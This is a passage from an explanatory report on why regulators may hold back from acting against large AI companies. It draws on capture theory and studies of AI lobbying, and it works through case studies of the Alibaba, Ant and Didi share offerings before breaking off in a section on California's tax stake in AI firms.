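# Why Governments May Hold Back from Regulating Large AI Firms: Capture, Appointments, Elections, Market Values and Public Offerings

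## Why a regulator might hold back

Regulatory forbearance is a public body's choice not to use a power it has, or to use it later or more weakly than it could. All regulators forbear to some degree, because no agency has the staff to pursue every breach it hears about. The choice becomes contentious when the firm that gains from it is large, politically connected or valuable to investors. Authorities in China, the United States and the European Union have faced that situation with technology companies several times since 2020. They now face it with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some of these companies have begun to sell shares to the public.

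Suppose a consumer-protection agency has evidence that a chatbot harms some of its users. The company behind the chatbot plans an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, in six weeks. The agency could open a case this month or wait until the shares have traded for a while, with the same law and evidence on either date. Officials who wait may fear the company's friends in government or being blamed if the offering fails. They may also have too few engineers or doubt that the evidence would hold up in court. An outsider would see the same inaction whatever the reason.

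### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

The best-known political explanation is economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit. Many economists then saw it as a public remedy for market failure that sometimes went wrong. The state can tax, forbid and compel, which no firm can do, so firms have good reason to want its help. They may seek subsidies, barriers against new rivals, rules that hamper substitute products, or legally enforced price-fixing. Barriers are usually worth more to them than subsidies, because newcomers would soon claim a share of any subsidy. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

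Elected politicians may go along with this because each voter loses little from it, while the industry gains a lot. Stigler put the cost of American oil import quotas at $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 for each American of the time. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, but a refiner with millions at stake would follow it closely. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries therefore makes ten organised opponents and earns little gratitude from voters. In return for favours, an industry provides what Stigler called the two things a party needs, votes and resources. The argument borrows from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson observed that members of a large group each gain little from a common effort and benefit whether or not they help, so most of them don't take part. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler concluded from this that producers,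 as the more compact group, would organise better than consumers.

The evidence in Stigler's 1971 article was mixed. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which competed with railways on short hauls. Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long and where roads were good. Those three variables accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. He acknowledged that a second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave much weaker results.

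Stigler was writing about rules that industries want. Holding back from regulation is an easier favour to grant, because it needs no vote and often no announcement. The people it harms must notice the inaction before they can object.

Later economists treated the agency as having interests of its own. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews this work, much of which uses a model with three tiers: a legislature, an agency and a firm. The legislature cannot observe the firm's true costs, but the agency sometimes can. If the agency learns something that would cost the firm money, the firm will offer up to that amount for its silence, in cash, favours or a future job. The legislature can respond by paying the agency more for reporting such information, or by writing rules that leave the firm less to gain from silence. Forbearance is hard to study in this setting because an agency that found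 nothing and an agency that found something and kept quiet send the legislature the same report.

### What would prove capture

Regulatory capture is the process by which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. People allege it far more often than they prove it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call it "very commonly misdiagnosed" and compare the usual reasoning to convicting a son of his father's murder because neighbours heard the two quarrel days earlier. The quarrel makes the son a reasonable suspect but doesn't prove his guilt.

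Their own definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, requires that regulation turn away from the public interest and towards the industry's, that it do so consistently or repeatedly, and that the industry's own intent and action bring this about. A single favourable decision therefore does not count as capture, and neither does a run of them that the industry did nothing to obtain. Applying the definition also requires deciding what the public interest is, which Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests reading from statutes that Congress passed, the president signed and the courts upheld. That works well when a statute tells an agency to act, but gives much less to measure against when the statute says only that the agency "may" act, as enforcement laws often do.

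In some famous cases of regulatory capture, the evidence is weaker than it first seemed. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, discusses the Federal Radio Commission's refusal to widen the broadcast band in 1927, which scholars long took for a favour to existing stations. Moss and a co-author found essentially no evidence of improper pressure, and they found that listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision. The Minerals Management Service, which many people called a rubber stamp for BP after the 2010 Gulf oil spill, did face industry pressure, but voters and legislators had also pushed it towards the industry and given it aims that could conflict. In mine safety, changes of political leadership affected enforcement beyond any influence the mining companies had.

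Moss and Carpenter also distinguish whether capture exists from how much damage it does. They treat a regulation as worth having if its benefits minus its costs reach a required minimum. Capture is weak if the regulation still meets that minimum after subtracting the loss from capture, and strong if it no longer does. They suspect that most regulation has weak capture and that strong capture is rare. They also think that "corrosive" capture, in which firms press for less regulation, is now probably considerably more common than the kind Stigler described, in which firms press for barriers against rivals. If forbearance towards a favoured firm counted as capture at all, it would be corrosive.

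### Influence without lobbying

The political scientist Charles Lindblom, in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and the essay *The Market as Prison* (1982), started from the fact that private firms in a market economy decide how much to invest and whom to hire. Voters hold officials responsible for prosperity, yet officials cannot order a company to build a factory. They can only make building one attractive. If the government adopts a rule that firms dislike, investment therefore falls, jobs disappear and the government loses votes, even if no firm has made a threat.

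In *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977), the sociologist Fred Block reached a similar conclusion when he asked why governments staffed by people who are not capitalists look after capitalists so reliably. Block argued that officials depend on business confidence. They need tax revenue and public support, both of which depend on investment, and firms' investment depends on how they feel about the government. Block found that this constraint loosens in wars and deep depressions, when the state directs much of the economy or business confidence has already collapsed, and that officials have used such periods to push through reforms that business opposed.

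The structural power of business is the influence firms have without lobbying, because officials fear losing investment, jobs or market value. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture excludes it, since the industry need not intend or do anything. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for AI. It does not count an outcome as capture if it would have happened without industry influence, even if industry gains from it. So an agency that spares an AI firm because it fears a market fall may be holding back for political reasons without being captured.

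Structural power is hard to document because it can work without any meetings that would leave a record. Occasionally officials acknowledge it themselves. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mentions German authorities who discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies. Without such statements, the theory can be made to fit any outcome, because the constraint can be called loose whenever a government regulates and tight whenever it does not. The theory becomes testable where the economic stake differs between two regulators, or where it changes over time for one of them, as it does with a share offering.

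### Two opposite charges about AI firms

Critics of AI companies use "capture" for two conflicting complaints. One is that the companies weaken or prevent rules. The other is that they welcome rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply.

The complaint about costly rules is closer to Stigler's theory, and it has good precedents outside AI. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two from Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further. Large drug companies bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators, and the compliance burden of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking law drove many smaller banks out of the market. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects that well-organised incumbents will also shape the AI statutes meant to restrain them, and that the public, whose interest is thin and scattered,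 will not stop them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes how AI rules could come to burden small firms without anyone planning it. A law that applies to models above a fixed threshold covers only the leaders at first, but after a few years of technical progress it also covers small firms that may be unable to comply.

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about weak or absent rules. Only three discussed the use of AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted that it mattered. One said that developers had no market position to defend because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. The other said that regulatory barriers matter little when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The first argument dates from early 2024 and no longer holds, since a company preparing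 to sell shares has a market position to defend. The second still holds for anyone hoping to compete at the frontier, but much less for small firms that build on other companies' models.

Companies that want no rules can also benefit from the fear of costly ones. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture, citing statements from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among others. Yet the complaint that regulation protects large firms from rivals and the complaint that large firms escape regulation can both be true if an agency enforces a demanding statute against small firms but waives it for large ones.

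### What researchers have measured in AI policy

Wei and colleagues made an early attempt to find out how influence over American AI policy works. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including four in Europe. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table of possible ways to influence policy, could add to it, and said which channels mattered most at the time.

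| Channel | What firms do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frame the problem and offer default standards | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials, testify | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers who reach policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Trade on the prestige of founders and engineers | 7 |
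| Media capture | Influence journalists and their coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns or officials | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stall standards bodies or rulemaking | 1 |
| Information overload | Flood officials with material | 1 |

Five more channels each came up in three to six interviews, including the revolving door (the movement of people between government posts and the firms those posts affect). These counts reflect the opinions of informed outsiders, who can notice lobbying more easily than private conversations. Most interviewees were uneasy but did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time.

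The interviews contain little about enforcement because no general-purpose AI rules were then in force in the United States, Britain or the EU. The most useful remark came from a grantmaker, who recalled advertisers using Facebook to target housing advertisements by race. The grantmaker said technology companies had broken old rules for as long as ten years because enforcers "didn't understand what was happening" and lacked the capacity to respond. Wei and colleagues report this under the heading of capture, but taken at face value it describes a lack of expertise, which by their own definition is capture only if industry influence caused it. The grantmaker added that each year without enforcement makes the next seem more normal, so a failure to enforce that began innocently may still end up protecting an industry.

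Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and searched for them in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They counted 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape the public story and attempts to avoid existing law or interpret it in contested ways. The argument that most often accompanied the instances was that regulation stifles innovation. They urge the public to treat capture as an emergency, although they say the study does not measure how far capture occurs. A count of instances in news stories depends on what reporters chose to cover, and it could rise even if a regulator resisted the pressure.

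*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from closer to the agencies. When an American agency proposes a rule, it must usually invite written comments and consider them. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. They dropped very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract every source that commenters cited, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

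Businesses cited few sources in their comments, which is evidence against the idea that companies capture agencies by burying them in technical material. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses also did not stand out for citing their own work. Over half of all self-citations came from just 38 commenters, who included companies, universities, trade bodies and advocacy groups. However, 64% of the research that businesses cited from their own work had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

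Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information. That seems right but narrow, because a company whose executives can meet the head of an agency doesn't need to cite sources in its public comments. A thinly sourced comment is therefore what one would expect from either a weak company or a very well connected one. The study also can't show whether any comment changed an official's mind, since many of the proposals never became rules.

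### The stages of a share offering

Theories of capture treat a firm's stake as roughly fixed, but an IPO changes both the stake and who holds it within months. This section describes the American sequence.

A public offering begins in private, when the company sends a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This document, usually on Form S-1, discloses the company's finances and risks. SEC staff reply with questions, and outsiders cannot read the draft. If the company loses value at this stage, the loss falls on founders, employees with shares and early investors. They are few and rich and they know one another, which makes them very nearly Olson's ideal pressure group. Other agencies may not know that an offering is coming, and those that do can act without moving any public price.

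The company must then publish the registration statement at least fifteen days before its executives start their investor roadshow. The document has to describe material legal proceedings, including any that the company knows a government authority is contemplating. This gives an agency much more leverage, because a letter announcing an investigation may oblige the company to rewrite its prospectus, delay the sale or accept a lower price. The company therefore has a strong reason to settle quickly. But acting also becomes harder politically. The offering is in the news, banks and early investors have money that depends on the date, and an official who disrupts it will have to explain why the matter could not wait a month.

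Pricing comes after the SEC declares the registration statement effective. The underwriting banks buy the shares at the agreed price and sell them to investors, and trading usually starts the next day. From then on, a fall in the share price hurts people who have just bought shares. If an agency knew of a serious problem and delayed action until after pricing, the new shareholders took on a risk that the agency could have revealed. This is the strongest reason for acting early, and officials who worry about "disrupting" an offering seldom dwell on it. Buyers can sue if the registration statement misled them, but the company cannot disclose a case that an agency is preparing without its knowledge.

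After a public offering, a lock-up prevents insiders and employees from selling their shares, often for about 180 days. Because they can't sell if the price falls, they still have a strong interest in regulators holding back. When the lock-up ends, they can sell and pass the risk to a wider public. The risk spreads further once a stock index adds the company, because funds that track the index have to buy the shares, and workers with pension savings in those funds become part-owners without having chosen to. Index providers differ in how soon they add a newly listed company.

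Olson's reasoning implies that pressure to hold back should ease after the lock-up, because a million small shareholders organise no better than a million consumers. Lindblom's implies that it should grow, because officials fear the loss itself, without a lobbyist pointing it out, and the share price shows it within minutes. The agency has also lost its strongest leverage by then, since the company has raised its money and can afford to litigate. If an agency delays a case to avoid a fuss before the offering, the case may be just as awkward to bring afterwards and harder to win.

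### Other reasons for doing nothing

An agency may lack the legal power to act. No specific statute covers much of what alarms people about AI, and general laws on fraud or product safety cover only some of the harms. Inaction for this reason should affect firms of every size, and its timing should not depend on when a firm goes public. The question then becomes why the legislature has not acted, and Carpenter and Moss warn against hasty conclusions about that. The filibuster, the two chambers of Congress and the presidential veto make American law hard to change, so a missing statute can reflect inertia as easily as lobbying.

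Lack of expertise is the rival explanation with the most support. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant's view that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate new technologies comprehensively, and so turn to the industry for guidance. Moss and Carpenter describe a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which lack of expertise alone makes policy look friendly to industry, even when regulators are honest. In some complex fields, relying on the firms may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. If lack of expertise is the cause, an agency would probably speed up as it hired specialists, and be slow with obscure firms as well as famous ones.

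Officials may also doubt that the harm is real, that it is large, or that the product caused it. Such doubt is reasonable when a technology changes every few months, but it should fade as evidence arrives. An agency that responds to each new finding by asking for more evidence has some other reason for holding back.

Some officials sincerely believe in light rules. Dickinson argues for "doing less" because lawmakers cannot foresee how a technology will develop, and the general law of fraud, contract and negligence already covers much of the damage. Maureen Ohlhausen, as a member of the Federal Trade Commission, called for "regulatory humility" for similar reasons. Officials' sincerity is easiest to believe when they held the view before taking office and apply it to firms without political connections. But sincere officials can still be influenced. James Kwak's idea of cultural capture, which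 Moss and Carpenter discuss, concerns regulators who have absorbed an industry's outlook so thoroughly that they believe advancing its agenda serves the public.

Competition with China is the hardest reason to classify. A government may reasonably fear that a rule would slow its own developers and leave a rival state ahead. Wei and colleagues' interviewees also regularly heard AI companies make this argument to policymakers. An official who repeats it may have reached it independently, learned it from a lobbyist, or found it convenient. Concern about China could explain restraint over the training of frontier models, but it explains much less about restraint over a consumer complaint against a chatbot, and it doesn't explain why a case should wait until after a share sale.

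### Five questions for judging a case

1. **Did the body have the power?** There has to be a law that gave this agency a remedy against this firm. Without one there was no forbearance, whatever the officials wanted.

2. **Did it know of the harm?** Complaints, inspection reports and company disclosures can fix a date. Ignorance is a defence only if the agency did not arrange it, for instance by declining to ask.

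3. **When did it act?** The date needs comparing with the offering, the election or the appointment that supposedly mattered, and also with the arrival of evidence and the agency's normal pace. Investigations often take years, so almost any delay will overlap with something suspicious.

4. **Is there a record of its reasons?** Emails, minutes and sworn testimony count for more than press statements, and an admission that embarrasses the speaker counts for most. A company's hopes prove little. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote that the new Interstate Commerce Commission could be made "of great use to the railroads", and scholars quoted the letter for decades as evidence of capture. As Carpenter and Moss point out, it shows only what Olney expected.

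5. **What did a body without the same stake do?** A foreign regulator, a state attorney general or a court may have faced the same facts with nothing to lose from a fall in the firm's value. If it acted on the same evidence, doubt about the harm becomes a poor excuse for the agency that waited. If it also held back, the political explanation loses much of its force. The comparison is only as good as the match between the two bodies' legal powers, and that match is rarely exact.

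## Alibaba, Ant and Didi: three offerings and their regulators

In January 2015, after Alibaba's record offering in New York, a Chinese agency put in writing that it had kept quiet about its concerns because of the share sale, which officials seldom admit. Other Chinese regulators handled two more large offerings, by Ant Group in 2020 and Didi in 2021, very differently. None of the three is an AI company. Alibaba runs online marketplaces, Ant handles payments and small loans, and Didi is a ride-hailing service, so the harms in question were fake goods, household debt and leaked data. The cases are still relevant to AI firms because officials had concerns about each company before its offering and made them public at different times. They did so four months after Alibaba's sale, two days before Ant's shares were due to start trading, and two days after Didi's shares started trading.

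### Alibaba's closed-door meeting

On 16 July 2014, two months before Alibaba's IPO, officials of the State Administration for Industry and Commerce (SAIC), which then policed Chinese marketplaces, met the heads of the company's main departments. They called the meeting "administrative guidance", a warning that stops short of a penalty. According to the SAIC's account, translated in Quartz's *The Chinese government has erased a damning report on Alibaba*, they raised 19 problems in five areas, and local officials added more. They complained of fake cigarettes and designer bags, unlicensed sellers, bribery among Alibaba's staff, and employees they suspected of tipping off shops under investigation. They also objected that merchants who joined big promotions on Tmall, one of Alibaba's sites, could not join promotions elsewhere.

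*Alibaba's Dispute With Officials Highlights Lack of Transparency* (2015), by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, adds that the SAIC's e-commerce director, Liu Hongliang, reportedly spoke of fines worth 1% of Alibaba's daily transactions. Alibaba's offering documents contained more than forty pages of risks but did not mention the meeting. In September the company raised $25 billion, then the largest IPO in history. China's sovereign wealth fund sold about $1 billion of shares in the offering and kept about $4 billion, so the Chinese state had a financial interest in the share price. The commission offers no evidence that SAIC officials had this stake in mind.

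The meeting became public because of a quarrel. On 23 January 2015 the SAIC reported that only 19 of 51 products it had bought on Taobao, Alibaba's largest shopping site, were genuine. Four days later Taobao's official social media account reposted an employee's open letter accusing Liu by name of breaking the rules. The next day the SAIC published its "white paper" on the July meeting, then deleted it from its website the same day.

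On 30 January a spokesman said the document was not a white paper and had no legal force. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, met the minister in charge of the agency the same day, and the minister praised the company's efforts to protect consumers. Rajagopalan, Ruwitch and Chan (2015), in *Alibaba meets with China regulator, controversial report retracted*, found no clear reason for the retreat. Ma later said "certain government officials" had not supported the SAIC. That would fit pressure on the agency from more senior officials, but it is Ma's own account, and his company had won the dispute.

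News reports differ slightly from the document on what the SAIC admitted. Bloomberg and Reuters (2015) reported that the agency had delayed publication to avoid affecting the IPO. In Quartz's translation, which omits a last page of general recommendations, officials say only that they held the meeting behind closed doors, "in order not to affect the progress of the work on Alibaba's listing". That clearly states the motive for the secrecy in July, but it is a weaker explanation for the silence until January, since the shares had been trading since September. The SAIC published the document one day after Alibaba attacked its director, and might never have done so without the quarrel.

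Even on the narrower reading, this is unusually good evidence, because the officials volunteered a motive that embarrassed them. It doesn't prove capture, because Carpenter and Moss's definition requires some action by the industry, and Alibaba said that it had never asked the SAIC to delay publishing anything. If Alibaba's denial is true, officials protected the listing without being asked, much as Lindblom's theory of business influence would predict. They told the company to clean up its sites and threatened it with fines, but they kept the warning from shoppers and investors.

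### The American lawsuits

Alibaba's shares fell 4.4% on the day the white paper appeared, a loss of roughly $11 billion, and almost 13% over two days, a loss of about $33 billion. The two-day loss overstates the white paper's effect, because Alibaba published its quarterly results on the second day, according to Reuters' *Alibaba says SAIC report flawed, preparing formal complaint* (2015).

Investors filed seven proposed class actions in the United States. A court combined them into one, which Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed in June 2016. Reuters reported in *Here's Why Alibaba Successfully Had a Lawsuit Over Its IPO Dismissed* (2016) that McMahon found the offering documents already warned extensively about counterfeits and the action regulators might take over them. On that view, investors would have learned little from news of one more meeting.

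In *Christine Asia Co. Ltd., et al. v. Jack Yun Ma, et al* (2017), three Second Circuit judges disagreed and revived the suit on appeal. They reasoned that investors would want to know about a specific threat of large, repeated fines, and that it was "virtually inconceivable" that Alibaba's top executives had not heard of it. They also criticised McMahon for assuming that the SAIC had withdrawn the paper because it was unreliable. The plaintiffs had suggested that Alibaba's influence over regulators explained the withdrawal, and at that stage the court had to draw reasonable inferences in their favour. The judges were deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case, and nobody ever proved them at trial.

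Alibaba settled for $250 million, of which the plaintiffs' lawyers received $62.5 million (Seal, 2019, *Rosen Law Gets $62.5M Award As Alibaba Deal Gets Final OK*). It settled a separate Californian case over the IPO for another $75 million (Robbins Geller, *Chicago Laborers Pension Fund v. Alibaba Group Holding Limited*). Together the settlements came to about 1% of the two-day fall in market value. Alibaba charged the $250 million against its own income, so investors who had bought at the IPO and never sold in effect helped pay their own compensation.

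The appeals judges held that, on the facts alleged, Alibaba had a duty to disclose the meeting even though the SAIC, which was not a defendant, had chosen to hold it in secret. Their order does not bind later courts, but the securities law they applied also covers American AI companies that sell shares. If a regulator privately warns such a company to avoid disrupting its offering, the company may have to choose between disclosing the warning and risking a lawsuit.

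### Ant Group: stopped two days before trading

Chinese regulators were lenient with Ant for years before they stopped its IPO. *How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth and took Ant's mega IPO* (Zhai, Zhu and Leng, 2020) draws on about a dozen anonymous interviews with officials, executives and investors. It reports that the central bank tried to regulate Ant's payment and wealth-management business in about 2015 but dropped the plan after Ma lobbied the central government. Ant denied that Ma had bypassed the regulators. Five interviewees attributed the general leniency partly to Ma's ties to senior officials and partly to national pride in his success.

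By late October 2020, Ant was about to raise $34.5 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the world's largest public offering. In Hong Kong, 1.55 million small investors had put up HK$1.3 trillion ($168 billion) to apply for shares, according to Caixin's *Ant Group to Refund IPO Investors Plus Fees and Interest* (2020). On the mainland, more than ten million people had bought into funds that planned to hold Ant shares.

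In a speech at a Shanghai conference on 24 October, with senior regulators expected in the audience, Ma complained that regulation was stifling innovation and that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality. On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives, and the government published draft rules for online lenders. The Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing there on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, and Ant then froze its Hong Kong listing.

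The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) halted the offering because the summons and a change in financial regulation together meant that Ant might no longer qualify to list. China's securities regulator said that stopping a "hasty" offering was responsible, according to *China's securities regulator says it backs Ant's blockbuster IPO suspension* (2020) from the state broadcaster CGTN.

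This official explanation has a factual basis. The draft rules required online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant had kept on its own books only 2% of the loans it arranged, and lending brought in close to 40% of its revenue. Anyone who bought shares based on the prospectus would have owned a business that was about to need far more capital. Zhai and colleagues add that regulators were surprised by the size of Ant's lending arm when they read about it in the IPO filings from late August.

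The new rules do not explain why the government acted only two days before the listing, since officials had been drafting them for months, as Euromoney's *Spinning Ant's IPO* points out. Half of Zhai and colleagues' interviewees said that the speech had triggered the escalation. Angry regulators compiled critical reports on Ant, political leaders asked for a full investigation, and officials rushed out the draft rules after written instructions from Vice Premier Liu He and others. According to Malay Mail (2020), the Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping had personally decided to halt the sale.

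In February 2021 the same newspaper offered another motive. It reported that an official investigation had found members of politically connected families behind some of Ant's investors, including a grandson of former president Jiang Zemin, whose allies Xi had purged. Euromoney judged the story well sourced but thought it "feels like spin". This explanation deserves less weight than the account of the speech, which several people gave within days of the suspension, because the officials who leaked it three months later had had time to choose a version that suited them.

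The speech, too, can only be part of the explanation. Lufax, a rival lender, had told investors during its own October offering that regulators wanted online lenders to fund 20% to 30% of joint loans, so the policy was already in progress. Regulators had wanted to rein in Ant for years, and the speech seems to have ended Ma's political protection, which had stopped them. Regulators' lack of expertise also played some part, since the filings surprised them, but it doesn't explain why the central bank had shelved a plan it had already drawn up.

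Small investors lost little. Underwriters returned their money with interest, though people who had borrowed to apply still owed interest on their loans. Caixin estimated that interest at HK$36 million to HK$284 million, and brokers quoted by the South China Morning Post estimated HK$60 million. Even the highest estimate is less than HK$200 (about $25) per applicant.

The suspension cost founders and early investors far more. Ma alone would have gained at least $27 billion on paper. Regulators ended their investigations in July 2023 with a fine of 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million) (Chen and Liu, *Ant Group gets 'very manageable' $984 million fine*, 2023). A day later Ant offered to buy back shares at a valuation of $78.5 billion, down from $315 billion in 2020 (Inquirer, *Ant's surprise share buyback values firm at steep 75% discount to IPO*, 2023). If the IPO had gone ahead and Ant's value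 had then fallen by the same proportion, buyers in the IPO would have lost about $26 billion. That estimate is rough because no open market set the buyback price, and officials might have treated Ant more gently if it had millions of small shareholders.

Alibaba's American shareholders also lost money, because Alibaba owned a large stake in Ant. They sued. In 2023 a judge dismissed their claims about the IPO. The D&O Diary's *Alibaba Settles Securities Suit Over Exclusivity Practices and Ant Group's Scuttled IPO* (2024) reports that Alibaba agreed to pay $433.5 million to settle the case. The surviving claims concerned Alibaba's demands that merchants sell only on its sites. SAIC officials had complained of a similar practice at the closed meeting ten years earlier.

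### Didi: a private warning, then a public review

In the weeks before Didi's listing, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) apparently raised concerns in private about the security of the company's network and the sensitivity of its mapping data. Its officials cautioned Didi to delay the listing until it had carried out an internal review, according to newspaper reports summarised by Fortune (2021). A person close to Didi said that the company went ahead because its investors were pressing for a payout (Euronews, 2021).

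Didi raised more than $4 billion and began trading in New York on 30 June 2021. On 2 July the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to stop offering the app. The review announcement, translated by DigiChina (*Translation*, 2021), cites national security and data risks and does not mention the share sale. Within days the CAC opened similar reviews of three more apps (Inside Privacy, *China Initiates Cybersecurity Review of Didi Chuxing*).

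Even if the CAC was worried in June, it may not have had the power to forbid the sale. The review rules then in force covered critical infrastructure operators buying network equipment and services, not companies listing abroad. China later changed the rules, and since February 2022 a platform that holds personal data on more than a million users has had to pass a review before listing in a foreign country. A lack of power would explain the CAC's conduct at least as well as any reluctance to upset investors. The reports of a warning also deserve some caution, because they came from unnamed sources after the crackdown had begun, when officials and the company each had reason to blame the other.

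Didi delisted from the New York Stock Exchange in June 2022, when its shares were trading more than 80% below the $14 offering price. Investors who had held their shares since the IPO had lost over $3 billion on paper. The review was one cause, but most Chinese technology shares also fell steeply that year. In July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for breaking data and security laws.

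### Who bore the loss

| Company | What officials did before trading | When the public learned | Who lost most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Warned it at a closed meeting | Four months after the listing | Buyers in and after the IPO |
| Ant | Drafted new rules, then stopped the sale | Two days before trading | Founders and early investors |
| Didi | Reportedly advised it to wait | Two days after trading began | Existing owners and new buyers alike |

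News of Alibaba's problem with counterfeits would have lowered the company's value whenever it came out. The SAIC kept the problem quiet until after the IPO, which shifted the loss from the sellers of the shares to the buyers. If the news had come out in July 2014 and lowered the offering price by 4.4%, buyers would have paid about $1.1 billion less. That money instead went to Alibaba and to existing shareholders who sold, including the sovereign wealth fund.

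Didi's early investors also lost heavily, in proportion to the shares they still held. Unlike the new buyers, they had some influence over the decision to go ahead and may have known about the CAC's advice. The CAC could easily have published that advice in June, which would have let buyers judge the risk for themselves. Of the three timings, the one in Ant's case did the least damage to the public, even if the motives behind it were the most political. Investors got their money back because no trading had taken place. Regulators would have done better still to act a month earlier, before a million and a half people had applied, many with borrowed money.

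The pattern might also reflect whose savings were at risk. Ant's buyers were largely people in mainland China and Hong Kong, whereas Alibaba and Didi sold their shares in New York, and the government may have cared more about its own savers than about foreigners. Authority might also explain it, because the Shanghai exchange could stop a listing in Shanghai but no Chinese body had similar authority over one in New York. Three cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

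### One-party rule as an objection

A sceptic could say that these cases don't apply to an agency that answers to judges and voters. Xi reportedly needed only an instruction to stop Ant's IPO, which would have been the world's largest, and Ma had no realistic way to challenge it. An American president who tried the same would quickly face lawsuits.

The objection applies well to Ant but much less well to Alibaba. Alibaba publicly attacked its regulator, which backed down within three days. Slightly more than half of 44,000 people in an online poll sided with Taobao, according to CECC, although Chinese state media had accused Alibaba of bullying. The central bank similarly abandoned its plan for Ant after lobbying of a kind familiar in Washington. Hong and Xu, who studied lawsuits against Alibaba, describe Chinese internet governance as fragmented, with many bodies pursuing different aims.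 Officials in that system can fear a popular company or a powerful patron even if they never face an election.

American courts also constrain regulators' action far more than their inaction. The SEC can issue a stop order against a registration statement for misleading disclosure, but not for harm to a company's customers, and only after notice and the chance of a hearing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An American agency would therefore struggle to repeat what China did to Ant, but a court would rarely force it to speak up if it stayed silent as the SAIC did. An American regulator would probably be less ready to interrupt a listing than the Chinese cases suggest, but these legal limits give no reason to think it would be less willing to wait.

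American enforcement is also harder for any single authority to stop. In China, the central bank gave way while Ma had the leaders' favour, and all the relevant regulators acted together once the leaders turned against Ant. In the United States, a state attorney general can sue a company that federal agencies have left alone, and Congress can demand the emails of officials who did nothing. These checks make it more likely that the public will eventually learn why an agency waited, though people may already have bought the shares by then.

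Investor losses are also an incomplete measure of the harm when a regulator stays silent about an AI company. Chinese shoppers went six months without hearing what the SAIC had told Alibaba, and nobody counted what they spent on fakes during those months. If an agency withheld evidence that a chatbot was harming its users until after an IPO, most of the people exposed would own no shares and would get nothing from a shareholder settlement.

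## California: safety bills, tax revenue and the restructuring of OpenAI

China's sovereign wealth fund owned shares in Alibaba while Chinese officials were deciding what to tell the public about the company. California has a less direct financial stake in AI companies, through its income tax. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia are all based in the state and pay many of their employees partly in shares, so the state collects more tax when those shares rise. California has also tried harder than most states to regulate these companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025. A month later, the state's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's conversion into a company that could sell shares to the public.

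### How share gains reach the budget

Income tax supplies nearly 60% of the General Fund, which pays for most state services, according to the State of California's *Revenue Estimates* of January 2026. Rates run from 1% to 12.3%, with a further 1% on income above $1 million. California taxes long-term capital gains at the same rates as wages, while the federal government taxes them at lower rates, as KQED explained in 2019.

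Technology companies often pay staff in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that "vest" in instalments, usually every month or quarter. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), the state legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, a unit becomes a share on the day it vests, and the share's price that day counts as ordinary pay. The employer withholds tax immediately, typically by selling some of the shares. If the employee keeps the rest and later sells at a higher price, the increase is a capital gain, which the state also taxes. A stock option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. With the ordinary kind, the difference between that price and the market price on the day the employee buys is taxed as pay.

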